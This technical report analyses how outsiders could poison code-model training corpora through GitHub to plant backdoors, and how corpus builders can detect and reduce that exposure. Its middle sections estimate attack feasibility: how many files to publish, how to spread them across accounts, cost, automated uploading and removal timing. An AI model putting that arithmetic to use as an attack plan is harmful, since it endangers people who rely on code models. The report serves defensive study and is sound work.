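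The amount of poison needed affects the estimate far more than any other factor. For a model trained on the whole corpus, changing the requirement from 250 files to 0.1% of tokens multiplies the number of files an attacker must publish by more than 11,000. Training on a sample of 500 billion tokens instead of the whole corpus multiplies it by about ten, and raising the chance that a published file is included from 77% to 100% would reduce it by less than a quarter.

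Even if an attack needs a fixed number of files, that number is very uncertain. The figure of 250 is for making a model output gibberish. For a backdoor that makes it output a harmful command, Hu and colleagues saw a very weak effect with 2,500 short documents and their strongest effect with about 500,000. If 77% of published documents end up in the training data, an attacker would have to publish about 650,000 to get 500,000 included. The minimum for this backdoor is unknown, so estimates could range from a few hundred files to several hundred thousand.

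Repeated training on the same corpus would help the attacker. With five passes, 50 poisoned files would produce 250 exposures, and the attacker would need to publish only about 65. This probably overstates the benefit, because a model may learn less from one file repeated five times than from five different files. Repetition is also less likely with a corpus of 4.9 trillion tokens than with the smaller one used to train StarCoder2.

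The formula gives no useful answer if all the poisoned files are near-copies of one another, because *u* then falls as fast as the number of files rises.

### Problems with the 77%

Because a repository counts toward the 77% if it kept even one file, the survival rate for individual files could be much lower. If every repository had ten files, and each file survived or failed independently, a survival rate of 14% per file would be enough to leave at least one file in 77% of the repositories. At that rate, an attacker would have to publish about 1,800 files instead of 325.

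The true rate for a poisoner's files could also be higher than 77%. Some of the repositories that lost all their files presumably held only copies of other projects or only data. BigCode found that 38.6% of the permissively licensed files in The Stack v1 were near-duplicates it could remove. An attacker who writes new source code would avoid most of those losses.

File counts are available for the previous corpus and vary greatly by language. The table compares the number of files in the deduplicated version of The Stack v2 with the number in the training data for the largest StarCoder2 model, both from *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*. The last column gives the number of files an attacker would need in the deduplicated version for 250 to remain in the training data.

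| Language | Deduplicated files | Files in training data | Share kept | Needed for 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 56.93 million | 56.19 million | 98.7% | 253 |
| C++ | 43.18 million | 42.23 million | 97.8% | 256 |
| JavaScript | 108.87 million | 66.91 million | 61.5% | 407 |
| Java | 154.28 million | 62.27 million | 40.4% | 619 |
| HTML | 90.23 million | 5.23 million | 5.8% | About 4,300 |
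| All 32 languages listed | 784.30 million | 528.44 million | 67.4% | 371 |

The training data contains almost exactly 200 GB each of Java and JavaScript, so a limit on size probably explains most of the loss in those languages. Python lost almost nothing, so a risk assessment for Python should assume that nearly every distinct file passes this step. An average across languages would understate the danger. These counts are from 2023 data and don't measure how many files remained after deduplication.

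Neither corpus gives a good figure for *c*. The 224 million repositories in The Stack v3 are those the crawler collected, so the base case assumes that it would collect the attacker's as well. For The Stack v1, BigCode managed to download 62% of listed repositories. Using that rate would raise the base case from 325 files to about 520, but a repository that its owner means to keep online should be more likely to be downloaded.

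Another problem is that the repository estimate has to multiply rates from different corpora, which treats the stages as independent when they probably aren't. For example, a file that closely resembles ordinary code may be more likely to pass the filters but also more likely to match a file already in the corpus. In HalfLife, each later probability applies only to pages that passed the previous stage, so the product is valid even if the stages are related.

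### Studies that measured part of the route

No published study seems to have put harmless marked files on GitHub and counted how many reached a training corpus. *Anti-AI in the Wild* comes closest. It tested code from Poison Fountain, a service that generates faulty text and code for website owners to feed to AI crawlers. The study ran 1,003 code samples, collected in August 2026, through a reproduction of the StarCoder2 filters. The filters passed 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of 2,000 unfiltered files from 104 GitHub repositories. The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

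At 93.6%, 250 files would require about 267, not 325. This is the best available evidence for *f*, because the code came from people who were actually trying to poison models. But the researchers did not upload any of it to GitHub, so the result does not cover collection or how much of the corpus a developer would use.

The same study shows that web crawlers can collect very little of what an attacker publishes. Poison Fountain can produce new material for every request, yet Common Crawl's six monthly crawls in the first half of 2026 stored only 14 documents from its main feed. The researchers also checked eight web addresses reported to run such tools, and five had no tool output in the archive. One of those blocked AI crawlers, for instance, and another returned only "too many requests" errors. GitHub suits an attacker better, because a crawler that reaches a repository downloads all its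 ordinary files at once.

Overlap between existing datasets gives a rough idea of how much a repository's inclusion depends on who builds the dataset. *OctoPack* (2023) compares CommitPack, a collection of code changes from 1.9 million repositories, with version 1.2 of The Stack, which had 18.7 million. Only 49.3% of CommitPack's repositories were also in The Stack, although 80.3% of its usernames were. A repository in one dataset can evidently be missing from another, even when the second is much larger and includes other work by the same person. The two datasets were built by different methods, so 49.3% is not the probability that a new repository would be included in a dataset.

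Researchers can also try to infer from a model's behavior whether it was trained on a repository, but this is unreliable. *BenchChecker* (2026) tested three models on 580 repositories created in the last three months of 2023, after the models' reported data cutoffs. The method flagged about 15% of them as probably included in the training data, compared with the 5% or so that its threshold would flag by chance. A more likely explanation than chance is that new repositories often reuse old code. All three models behaved as if they had been trained on one collection of Java teaching projects, and a project with the same name and similar content had been on GitHub since 2018. A test like this can show that a model was trained on similar code, but not that a crawler copied a particular repository.

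### Costs, removals and timing

Creating as many repositories as the smaller estimates require would cost an attacker very little. GitHub doesn't charge for public repositories, and a language model can write the files. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write their poisoned documents from combinations of 20 subject areas, 500 topics in each and up to 50 styles, enough for 500,000 different documents. Working programs would need more checking than those short pieces of prose, but the attacker would need only a few hundred or a few thousand files.

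Uploading can also be automated with a public tool, mentioned in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, that puts poisoned code into repositories and uploads them to GitHub. The researchers did not test it because doing so would have meant creating accounts and publishing the repositories. It is therefore unknown how many such repositories GitHub would remove, or how soon. There also seems to be no public figure for how many repositories a new account can create before GitHub intervenes. Such a limit would almost certainly matter to an attacker who needed 380,000 repositories, but might never matter to one who needed 33.

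Removals could raise the estimate. If poisoned repositories were removed before a crawl at the 90.4% rate that He and colleagues found for repositories with fake star campaigns, the base case would rise from 325 files to about 3,400. That figure is probably too high, because many of those repositories were obvious bait for malware.

The timing of the next crawl is uncertain, so the files may have to stay online for years, which makes removals more likely. If GitHub removes 5% of the remaining poisoned repositories each month and the next crawl comes after two years, about 29% would still be there, and the attacker would have to publish about 1,100 files. At 2% a month, about 62% would remain, and the attacker would need about 520 files. Both removal rates are invented, but at either rate a two-year wait increases the number of files needed without making a small attack impractical.

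These averages don't account for the risk of losing every file at once. If each file were included or excluded independently, a small margin would be enough. With a run of 500 billion tokens, publishing 3,500 files instead of 3,200 would give about a 95% chance that at least 250 are used. But a single suspension can remove every repository in an account, and adding files to the same account doesn't protect against that. Sampling whole repositories instead of individual files would also make the outcome less predictable. With ten files in each repository, the number of files used would typically vary about three times as much.

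For scale, He and colleagues found 18,617 GitHub repositories with fake star campaigns. Most of the estimates for a fixed number of files are well below that, including the estimate of 3,200 repositories for 2,500 files and a sampled run. Poisoning 0.1% of the code tokens would take about 20 times as many repositories as He and colleagues found, even with ten poisoned files in each, and all of them would have to stay online until the crawler reached them.

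## Malicious content already found in public repositories and models

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an outsider planting a backdoor in a deployed model through the code it was trained on. Attackers have altered thousands of GitHub repositories, open corpora contain vulnerable and even malicious files, and commercial models sometimes write code that contacts scam sites, but no known incident includes all of these steps.

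### Malware campaigns on GitHub

PolinRider, which security researchers link to North Korea, is the campaign with the most detailed figures. It aims to steal passwords and cryptocurrency from programmers, not to influence language models. The security company Apiiro counted at least 7,609 affected repositories under 2,330 accounts, according to ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026). Most of the accounts belong to individual developers.

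The hackers first get malware onto a developer's computer, for instance through a fake job application with a take-home programming test. The malware then uses the developer's GitHub access to put malicious code into repositories the developer already owns. It rewrites an old commit rather than adding a new one, and keeps the original author, message and date. The malicious code therefore looks older than it is, so a corpus builder who took only older commits to avoid recent attacks could still collect it.

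PolinRider spread quickly in 2026. OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious open-source code, reported 675 affected repositories on March 8. Five weeks later, OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider DPRK Attack Expands Across GitHub* reported 1,951. In another OpenSourceMalware count, of 2,417 repositories, individual users owned 93.5%, and the worst-hit account had 25. Apiiro counted 2,040 repositories hit between October 27 and November 6, or about 185 a day.

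These are running totals from different researchers, and some owners have presumably cleaned up their repositories, so the totals don't show how many were infected at any one time. SecurityWeek's *North Korean Hackers Target Open Source Developers in Supply Chain Attacks* dates the start of the campaign to December 2025. The crawl for The Stack v3 ended in August 2025, too early to collect the campaign's files, but a large crawl in 2026 could well have collected some.

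Other attackers have reached similar numbers of repositories. Hackread's *5,561 GitHub Repositories Hit by Megalodon Supply Chain Attack in Six Hours* describes a May 2026 campaign called Megalodon that pushed 5,718 commits to 5,561 repositories within six hours. The attackers committed under the names of automated services, such as "build-bot". Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* describes a campaign much like PolinRider, in which infected developers' repositories help infect other developers.

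Less is known about how long malicious repositories stay online. *How I found 10,000 GitHub repositories distributing Trojan malware* (Orchid, 2026) describes copies of other people's projects with a link to a malicious download added to the readme file. Orchid reported two of them, and GitHub removed them about six weeks later. A repository online for six weeks would have about a 52% chance of being collected in the 81-day crawl used as an illustration earlier. Two repositories are too few to give a typical removal time, but they show that GitHub can take weeks to act even after someone reports a repository.

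The biggest campaign fared worse. Apiiro's *Over 100,000 Infected Repos Found* reports that GitHub deleted most of the malicious repositories after learning about them.

### How much of this would reach a corpus

An attacker with PolinRider's reach would have more than enough repositories for most of the fixed-count estimates in the previous section. If all 7,609 repositories were online during a crawl, each held ten different poisoned files, and 77% of those files reached the finished corpus, it would contain about 59,000 of them. That is far more than 250 or 2,500, but well short of the 500,000 short documents used in Hu and colleagues' strongest results.

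GitHub can end an attack run from one account with a single suspension, but PolinRider's repositories are spread over more than 2,000 real accounts, with an average of about three each. The repositories had their own history before the attack, so a rule that favors older repositories would not keep them out. A star threshold might exclude many of them, since personal projects often have few stars.

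The malicious files these campaigns use would work poorly as training poison because they repeat the same code. The security company SafeDep found one of PolinRider's programs in 375 repositories, The Hacker News reported in November 2026. The program is a 58-line Python script that fetches further code through Ethereum, a public cryptocurrency network. If the copies are identical, exact deduplication would reduce them to one.

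According to OpenSourceMalware, earlier versions of PolinRider added scrambled JavaScript to the configuration files of existing projects. Those files may differ enough to survive deduplication. However, scrambled code is often on one very long line, and The Stack v3's filters drop most files with a line longer than 1,000 characters.

Deduplication would also remove most of the code in the repositories that Orchid found, because it is identical to the code in the original projects. The altered readme files might remain. The Stack v3's rule against unpopular forks wouldn't exclude these copies, because they aren't registered as forks.

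These campaigns are good evidence of how many repositories an attacker can alter. They don't reliably indicate how many different poisoned files would remain in a training corpus, because the attackers had no reason to vary their code for one.

### Vulnerable and malicious files in The Stack

Open corpora do contain harmful files. Jahanshahi and Mockus found 19,944 files that later received security fixes in a smaller training version of The Stack v2, or about one in 4,400 of its 87.2 million files. The fixes addressed 6,947 different vulnerabilities from the CVE list, a public catalog of known security flaws.

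In samples from the full version of The Stack v2, Jahanshahi and Mockus found that, of the files that later received a bug fix, 2.36% had a fix that mentioned a catalogued vulnerability. Scaling up to the full version's 583 million files gives an estimate of roughly 410,000 vulnerable files, or one in 1,400. The same calculation for the smaller version gives about 24,000, close enough to the actual count to suggest that the larger estimate is reasonable.

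The counts could be too low or too high. Jahanshahi and Mockus searched commit messages for CVE numbers, so they missed flaws that nobody had found and flaws that developers fixed without citing a number. They may also have counted files that were never vulnerable, because a commit that mentions a vulnerability can change unrelated files too.

The 19,944 files far outnumber the poisoned files in most experiments, but the counts aren't comparable because there are fewer than three files per vulnerability, while a poisoner would repeat the same insecure pattern hundreds of times. Some broad types of weakness are much more common, such as the path traversal code that Aghakhani and colleagues found hundreds of times in ordinary repositories.

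There is less evidence about files written to do harm. BigCode removed malicious files from The Stack v1.2, so malware had reached at least one open code corpus. In text corpora, the clearest case of planted material is the single Nepenthes page in FineWeb, which had no known effect on any model.

### Whether models repeat bugs from their training data

A vulnerable file in a corpus affects users only if it changes what a model writes. Jahanshahi and Mockus assumed it might, but did not test this. In *Model See, Model Do?* (2026), Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues tested whether ordinary bugs have this effect, using 16,899 faulty Java statements, each paired with its correction. They studied open models trained on The Stack v2, including StarCoder2 and JetBrains' Mellum.

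To check whether the models had seen each version, they used a searchable index of The Stack v2 that stores fingerprints of short passages. The index contained neither version for 67% of the pairs. When it contained only one version, that was more often the correction than the bug.

Even so, when Al-Kaswan and colleagues had the models complete the code, the models reproduced the faulty line far more often than the correct one. This tendency was stronger when the training data contained the faulty version, and training on only the corrected version helped very little. However, two of the probability scores favored the corrected code regardless of which version was in the training data.

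This is fairly good evidence that code in a corpus affects a model's output, because the researchers could check the training data. It doesn't prove that a particular file caused a particular bug. The faulty lines in the corpus may also be easier to write by mistake, and nobody retrained a model without them to see whether it still made the same mistakes. Because the models tend to write the faulty line in general, a bad suggestion also isn't enough to show that a model trained on that exact code.

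### Scam addresses in generated code

*Scam2Prompt* (Chen, Saba and colleagues, 2025) examined how often code generated by commercial models contains a scam's web address. The training data of these models is largely undisclosed.

The researchers started with two databases of known scam addresses and found 28,570 pages that were still online and readable. They used language models to turn the text of these pages into 265,114 programming requests. They gave the requests to GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3 and checked every address in the resulting code with three detection services. An address counted as malicious if any service flagged it.

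The four models wrote more than a million programs. Chen and colleagues report that an average of 4.24% were malicious, with rates from 3.19% to 5.94% depending on which models wrote the requests and the code. That average gives each of the 12 combinations of models equal weight. Across all programs combined, 4.15% were malicious.

The researchers had language models write the requests and told them to aim for requests that would lead a model to one specific page, so neither figure means that one in 25 ordinary programs contains a scam address. Many requests also named the scam site, so a model could copy the address without having learned it in training. All four models produced malicious code for 3,150 of the requests, and 1,991 of those requests (63%) explicitly mentioned a scam address or domain.

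The other 1,159 are better evidence of what the models had learned, though they make up only 0.44% of all requests. Chen and colleagues manually checked these and a sample of the requests that named a scam site, and kept 1,377 as a test for newer models. The table shows how often seven models from 2025 wrote malicious code. The last column leaves out requests that named a scam site.

| Model | All 1,377 requests | The 1,035 that named no scam site |
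|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.9% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 22.0% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.3% | 35.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 43.4% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.4% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| DeepSeek Chat V3.1 | 47.3% | 48.8% |

These rates are high partly because Chen and colleagues chose requests on which all four earlier models had failed. They call this a stress test and warn against reading the results as rates for normal use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best largely because it refused 40% of the requests. The models are more than a year old, so their successors may behave differently.

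Moderation tools would often have failed to stop the output from reaching users. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged none of 3,452 malicious programs from the stress test, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 8.4%. Both are designed mainly to detect harmful language, which a short program with a malicious web address may not contain.

### Where the models learned the addresses

Chen and colleagues conclude that scam material has contaminated training data on a large scale. In the 2025 test, the models, which had no search tools, produced 1,853 malicious domains in response to requests that named no scam site. Only 748 of these domains were in the databases the researchers started with. The models had probably learned at least some of the 1,853 in training.

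But a model can produce a scam page's address without having seen the page. The requests used distinctive words from the page, which may have included the name of a product or company, and a model could guess the domain from that name, especially if the scammer had chosen an obvious one. Chen and colleagues also point out that 2,029 malicious domains appeared in the output of all four original models, and suggest that the developers had collected much the same web pages. However, the models had also answered the same requests, many of which named a domain, so some of this overlap would have occurred even if their training data had differed.

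Even addresses that a model did learn in training may have come from sources other than a scammer's code, such as the scam sites themselves, forum posts, or warnings. One of the two databases is a public GitHub repository that lists scam addresses so that software can block them. A model trained on such a list might learn that an address exists without learning to avoid it.

The study is therefore moderate evidence that models pick up harmful addresses from public data, and much weaker evidence that they get them from code repositories. It doesn't show that anyone published the addresses to influence a model, since scammers already had good reason to put them where people would find them.

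### Text planted for models to find

In one documented case, scammers planted material on GitHub, and ChatGPT later recommended their service. In November 2024, a user asked ChatGPT for a program to buy tokens on pump.fun, a cryptocurrency trading site. The code sent the user's private wallet key to the scammers' service, and within 30 minutes someone had taken about $2,500.

Chen and colleagues report that the scammers had spread documentation for the service on GitHub, Stack Exchange and other sites popular with programmers. The documentation's wording closely matched the user's request, and pump.fun had no competing official service. The security firm Scam Sniffer said one GitHub user had created several repositories to manipulate AI models, according to CryptoSlate's *Blockchain security firm warns of AI code poisoning risk*.

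The case became known as AI poisoning, and Chen and colleagues use it as their main example of the danger from training data. But an editor's note in the CryptoSlate article says ChatGPT seems to have found the service through a live web search, because a screenshot of the conversation shows a list of sources.

The dates also suggest that ChatGPT found the domain through a search. The scammers had registered it only two months before the theft. Chen and colleagues list October 2023 as the end of GPT-4o's training data, so if the user's version of ChatGPT ran on that model, the domain was nearly a year too new to be in its training data. The case shows that planted repositories can affect a model's answer, but it almost certainly isn't evidence that they affected its training.

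GitHub quickly removed the fraudulent repository after the victim reported it, according to heise online's *ChatGPT: Code with fraudulent API costs programmers 2500 US dollars*. However, Chen and colleagues found the scam still running in August 2025 at a slightly different address.

A case in Trend Micro's *The Mirage of AI Programming* is more consistent with training, but there is no sign that anyone planted the text. ChatGPT suggested a software package called ts-migrate-parser, and Trend Micro's researchers found only one mention of it online, in a document added to a public GitHub repository in June 2023. They thought the model might have trained on that document, but also suggested that the package might be private with public documentation. An AI model may also have written the document. One matching name is too little evidence to choose between these explanations.

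### Why a backdoor might go unnoticed

At least one released model family, Gaperon, contains backdoors learned from its pretraining data. Its own developers added them as harmless triggers that make the models switch languages. This confirms that a released model can contain such backdoors, but not that an outsider could get them into a corpus.

The absence of a confirmed attack is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor, and a user who received insecure code would probably take it for a normal mistake. To confirm an attack, an investigator would have to show that a trigger reliably produces the payload, that matching files were in the training data, and that someone had published them to poison a model. Few developers release their training data, so for most commercial models only the developer could check whether the files were there.

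## How a corpus builder can measure and reduce exposure

A corpus builder can measure what share of an outsider's files will reach the training set, while the outsider can only guess. The builder can also make poisoning harder at each step, from the crawl to the finished model. Researchers have tested some defenses on small fine-tuning sets, but apparently none on a code corpus of billions of files. Nobody seems to have tested several of the measures below against poisoning, but they are reasonable precautions.

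### Records and timing

The easiest precaution is to record each file's repository, owner and commit, along with the date the crawler first saw it. These records don't stop poisoning, but if one file turns out to be malicious, they let the builder find everything else from the same source. The crawler's date is useful because attackers can falsify commit dates, as they did in the PolinRider campaign. A builder could also compare each commit's date with the date GH Archive recorded the push, though this comparison is untested. A gap of several years would justify a closer look, although many programmers upload old work for innocent reasons.

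Carlini and colleagues propose integrity hashes for datasets that list web addresses instead of storing the content. The dataset's maintainer publishes a fingerprint of each item as first collected, and later users discard anything that no longer matches. This prevents an attacker from swapping the content, but it also discards items that changed for harmless reasons. One dataset from 2018 listed 3.3 million images. Of these, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

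Code should lose much less, because Git computes a commit's identifier from its contents. A developer who requests a recorded commit gets either the same files or nothing. But a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since it was first copied, so poison already in that copy would pass.

Carlini and colleagues also suggest two changes to the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots. One is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't predict when a particular article's turn will come. If editors take Δ hours to undo a malicious edit and the snapshot takes *T* hours, the protected share of articles is

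1 − Δ/*T*

With an average Δ of 2.5 hours and a 24-hour snapshot, that is about 90%. On GitHub, random timing would help only against short-lived changes to other people's projects.

The other change is to hold each snapshot before releasing it and apply any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that extending the wait from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits caught from 50% to 90%. They warn that attackers could use fake accounts to repeat an edit, choose articles that few people watch, or make changes that look valid to a human reader.

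A code corpus could use a similar hold. The builder would copy the repositories, wait, and then drop any that GitHub had taken down and any changes that maintainers had reverted. This need not have delayed The Stack v3, which was released almost a year after its crawl ended. The builder might also lose little ordinary code, because few of the ordinary repositories in He and colleagues' study of fake stars had disappeared from GitHub.

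A hold works only if someone notices the poison. If GitHub removed 5% of poisoned repositories a month (the higher of the two rates assumed earlier), a three-month hold would eliminate only about 14% of them.

Builders could also refuse repositories younger than, say, six months. That would exclude many repositories from throwaway accounts, but also code for the newest libraries. It wouldn't stop a patient attacker or one who takes over an old account. Applying the delay to new commits as well would protect against some takeovers, but would make the corpus even less current. No one has tested either version on a code corpus.

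### Limits on owners and copies

A cap on the number of files from one owner would prevent a single account from supplying all the poison, but a simple cap would also exclude legitimate code. Schuster and colleagues calculated that their attack's 800 or more files would look unusual in one repository, since only 1.5% of repositories had more or bigger files. But repositories with more than 180,000 lines, the average size of that poison, supplied about 42% of the lines in their training corpus, so dropping big repositories would remove a lot of useful code.

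A cap on files per owner that is low enough to hinder a small attack would also affect ordinary projects. Even a cap of 50 would add little work for an attacker, who could spread the 325 files in the earlier base case across seven accounts. The same cap would cut into many harmless projects, because the average repository in the full version of The Stack v3 has 70 files.

A builder would probably do better to cap repeated content, by limiting how many files containing the same rare string, web address or function call can come from one owner or group of linked accounts. The builder could link accounts by a shared email address in their commits, or by the coordinated starring that He and colleagues' tool searches for. A cap would do little against a campaign like PolinRider, which worked through real developers' accounts, and it is untested as a defense against poisoning.

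A corpus builder choosing which copy of a duplicated file to keep shouldn't rely on stars alone. One option is to favor the repository that appeared first in the builder's earlier snapshots, then take that repository's newest version of the file. The builder would keep the original project's version over an altered copy in a newer repository, even if an attacker had bought thousands of stars for the newer one. The rule would fail if an attacker took over the original project, and it could favor an abandoned project over a better-maintained copy. No one has measured how well it reduces poisoning.

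Carlini and colleagues mention a stricter idea for web data: trust an item only if it appears on many different sites. This would work poorly for code. Most distinct files in The Stack v2 appeared in only one project, so requiring even two projects would discard most of the corpus.

### Scanning for harmful code

Besides scanning for known malware, a builder could use a list of security fixes to find files with known vulnerabilities and replace them with their fixed versions. That would improve the corpus even if nobody had tried to poison it. But neither check is likely to detect new insecure code written by an attacker.

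Static analyzers, which look for risky patterns without running the code, can catch some poisoned samples. In *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, Improta (2025) tested one analyzer, Semgrep, on 1,200 short Python samples. The poisoned samples paired insecure code with ordinary descriptions of what the code should do, and had no trigger. When 60 samples were poisoned, Semgrep found 35 of them and also flagged 80 clean ones. When none were poisoned, it flagged 91.

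Language models may be better at this, and newer ones can detect much of the insecure code that attacks such as CodeBreaker disguise. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* tested OpenAI models on 300 insecure samples, half disguised to evade static analyzers and half to evade GPT-4 as well. Without being told which flaw to look for, GPT-4 detected 36% of the first half and 12% of the second. GPT-5 mini detected about 95% of both. Every sample was insecure, though, so the test didn't measure how often the models would flag safe code.

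Having a model read the whole corpus would be expensive but possible. The same researchers' spending on GPT-5 mini works out to $0.27 to $1.48 per million tokens, depending on the method. At those prices, scanning 4.9 trillion tokens would cost roughly $1.3 million to $7.2 million.

### Looking for triggers in the data

A builder could also look for unusual associations that recur across unrelated repositories, such as the link between trigger and command in Hu and colleagues' poison. The builder could list addresses and rare strings that were absent from earlier snapshots but suddenly appear in files from many new owners. A popular new library would look much the same at first, so someone would have to check the results. The search would also miss a common insecure choice such as ECB.

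Schuster and colleagues suggest searching for the features of one likely target, such as a particular company's code. They expect this to work but point out that a builder can't do it for every possible target. A company training its own model could reasonably do it for its own name and projects.

KillBadCode, a tool described in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025), searches a dataset for triggers. It trains a simple word-prediction model on about 2,000 clean code samples, then deletes tokens one at a time from each suspect sample and checks whether the remaining code becomes more predictable. It adds up the effects over the whole dataset, treats the ten tokens whose deletion most improved predictability as likely triggers, and removes every sample containing one.

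The researchers tried five attacks on each of four tasks, with 1% of the training samples poisoned. KillBadCode found all the poisoned samples, but it also removed an average of 2% to 10% of clean samples, depending on the task, and up to 23% for one attack. When the researchers chose more natural triggers to evade it, it still found about 95% of the poisoned samples.

These results may not carry over to a large corpus. The lowest poison rate tested was 1%, and 250 files among billions would contribute very little to the totals that KillBadCode ranks. The tool also ignores comments and can't detect an attack that adds no trigger. Speed is less of a problem. KillBadCode processed about 252,000 Python functions in 43 minutes. At that rate, seven billion functions would take roughly 20,000 machine-hours, or less than a day on 1,000 machines, though whole files would take longer.

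Two older methods look for poison in a trained model's internal activity. Activation clustering groups training samples by the activity they produce, and spectral signatures identify samples whose activity stands out along the main directions of variation. Both require a model already trained on the suspect data. The table compares their results with those of the other tools.

| Method and test | Poison found | Clean samples wrongly flagged |
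|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, Schuster and colleagues | 73–100% | 34–88% |
| Spectral signatures, Schuster and colleagues | 39–100% | 18–90% |
| Spectral signatures on CodeT5+, Improta, 5% poison | 28% | About 9% |
| Semgrep, Improta, 5% poison | 58% | 7% |
| KillBadCode, 1% poison | 100% | 2–10% on average, by task |

Schuster and colleagues even gave the two older methods examples of the attacker's own poison, which a real builder would not have.

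### Why false alarms matter

A false-positive rate that looks tolerable in a small test produces an enormous number of false alarms in a full training corpus. UltraData-Code had 7.1 billion files after basic cleaning. If Semgrep flagged 7.6% of them, as it did in Improta's unpoisoned set, the builder would have about 540 million flagged files. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned files and Semgrep caught 58% of them, only about one flagged file in 3.7 million would be poisoned.

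Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would produce 7.1 million false alarms. At a minute per file, checking them would take one person about 59 working years. Better tools help, and so does a second, independent check that narrows the list before anyone reads it.

The builder could skip the review and delete every flagged file, which would remove 7.6% of the corpus. That loss might be acceptable if it were random, but security scanners tend to flag code that handles passwords, encryption or user input. Deleting the flagged files could leave the model with fewer examples of how to do these things safely, though that effect also needs testing.

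### Counting marked files

A builder can measure inclusion directly by adding harmless marked files at the start of its own pipeline. This should be fairly cheap, because the files go through a run that the builder has to do anyway:

1. Write 1,000 harmless programs that differ from one another as much as ordinary projects do. Give each a unique mark made of invented words, since a random string might look like a password and trigger the privacy filter.
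2. Put the programs in local repositories with the details a stranger's project would have, such as no stars and a recent creation date.
3. Add these repositories to the crawler's output and run the pipeline with its usual settings.
4. Count the marked files after each step, then remove them before training.

Keeping the test off GitHub prevents the files from entering other people's corpora. The numbers below are invented to show how the results might look.

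| After this step | Marked files left | Share kept in this step |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the crawl | 1,000 | – |
| License checks | 960 | 96% |
| Deduplication | 930 | 97% |
| Content filters | 850 | 91% |
| Language limits and sampling | 620 | 73% |

The inclusion probability is then about 62%. If the files survive or fail independently, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

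With *p* = 0.62 and *n* = 1,000, this is 59% to 65%. An attacker who needed 250 files in the corpus would have to publish about 400 (385 to 424). For The Stack v3, the published figures are consistent with any number from about 250 to 1,800.

Files in the same repository often have the same outcome, which makes the result less certain. Suppose the 1,000 files came from 100 repositories of ten files each, and the correlation between outcomes in the same repository was 0.5. The variance would be 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large, and the interval would widen to about 55% to 69%. Using 1,000 separate repositories avoids this problem, although some tests should use larger repositories to resemble a likely attack.

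If none of the 1,000 independent files survived, the probability of survival could still be as high as about 0.3%, the upper 95% confidence limit. At that rate, an attacker could get 250 files into the corpus by publishing around 83,000.

The result applies only to the kind of file tested. A builder might test 250 files in each of four languages or types of program, but the margin of error for each group would then be about six percentage points instead of three. The test also doesn't measure whether the crawler would find a new repository or whether GitHub would remove it first.

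Graf and colleagues' filter test on web pages is a precedent for this method, but there seems to be no published version for code.

### Testing and repairing the trained model

Some poison may still get through, so the developer should also test the finished model. CodeScan, the tool tested in *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs*, needs neither the training data nor the trigger. It gives the model unfinished programs that normally lead to safe code, tries possible next tokens one at a time, and collects the continuations. If many continuations share the same structure, a language model checks that structure for a particular vulnerability.

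The researchers fine-tuned 84 poisoned models and 27 clean ones, all with about 7 billion parameters. CodeScan flagged every poisoned model but, judging by its precision scores, recovered the wrong code from three of them. It also flagged 7.4% of clean models on average. A scan took just under an hour.

CodeScan's user has to choose which vulnerabilities to scan for in advance. Scanning for 50 of them would take about two days. If each scan independently had a 7.4% chance of a false alarm, the 50 scans would almost certainly flag a clean model at least once. In the tests, the poison made up 1% to 5% of the fine-tuning data, so it is unclear whether CodeScan would detect the weaker effect of a few hundred files scattered through pretraining.

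A suspicious result doesn't prove that someone poisoned the model, because code models can also have "natural" backdoors, weaknesses that behave like backdoors although nobody injected them. Most of the defenses tested in *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), including KillBadCode, did not reduce these weaknesses consistently.

A backdoor may be easier to remove than to detect. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) describes a method that edits a model's weights to suppress its response to a trigger. Someone must identify the trigger first, but the method requires no retraining. It reduced the success rate of code injection attacks to 0%, with little change in the model's other abilities.

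A developer can use fine-pruning without knowing the trigger. It removes the least active parts of a model and then trains the rest on clean data. When Schuster and colleagues used it on their poisoned GPT-2 model, the model went from always suggesting ECB first to never doing so. The share of correct completions that appeared among its top five suggestions fell from 92.6% to 90.5%. For Pythia, that share fell further, from 88.6% to 81.6%, and the model still suggested SSLv3 first in 7.3% of cases. Both were small models from 2020. A developer would hesitate to accept such a loss of accuracy without evidence of poisoning.

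Users can also scan the code a model writes. This protects against ordinary mistakes as well as poison, but only if the scanner can detect the flaw, and programmers may learn to ignore a scanner that often raises false alarms. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend screening commands before they run and limiting what the agent can access. Those limits could stop an agent from running an attacker's program, but not from writing a subtly insecure one that a person later installs.

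### Choosing which protections are worth the lost data

To help decide whether a filtering rule is worth using, a builder can run the marked-file test with and without it, then compare the share of marked files the rule removes with the share of ordinary code it removes. A rule that removes as much ordinary code as SantaCoder's five-star threshold would need to provide a lot of protection to be worth using.

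Many filtering rules protect less than they seem to. If a filter cut the inclusion probability in the example from 62% to 31%, the attacker would need about 800 files instead of 400. Even a filter that stopped 90% of the poison would raise the number only to about 4,000, which a language model could write. Such filters help more against attacks that already need hundreds of thousands of files.

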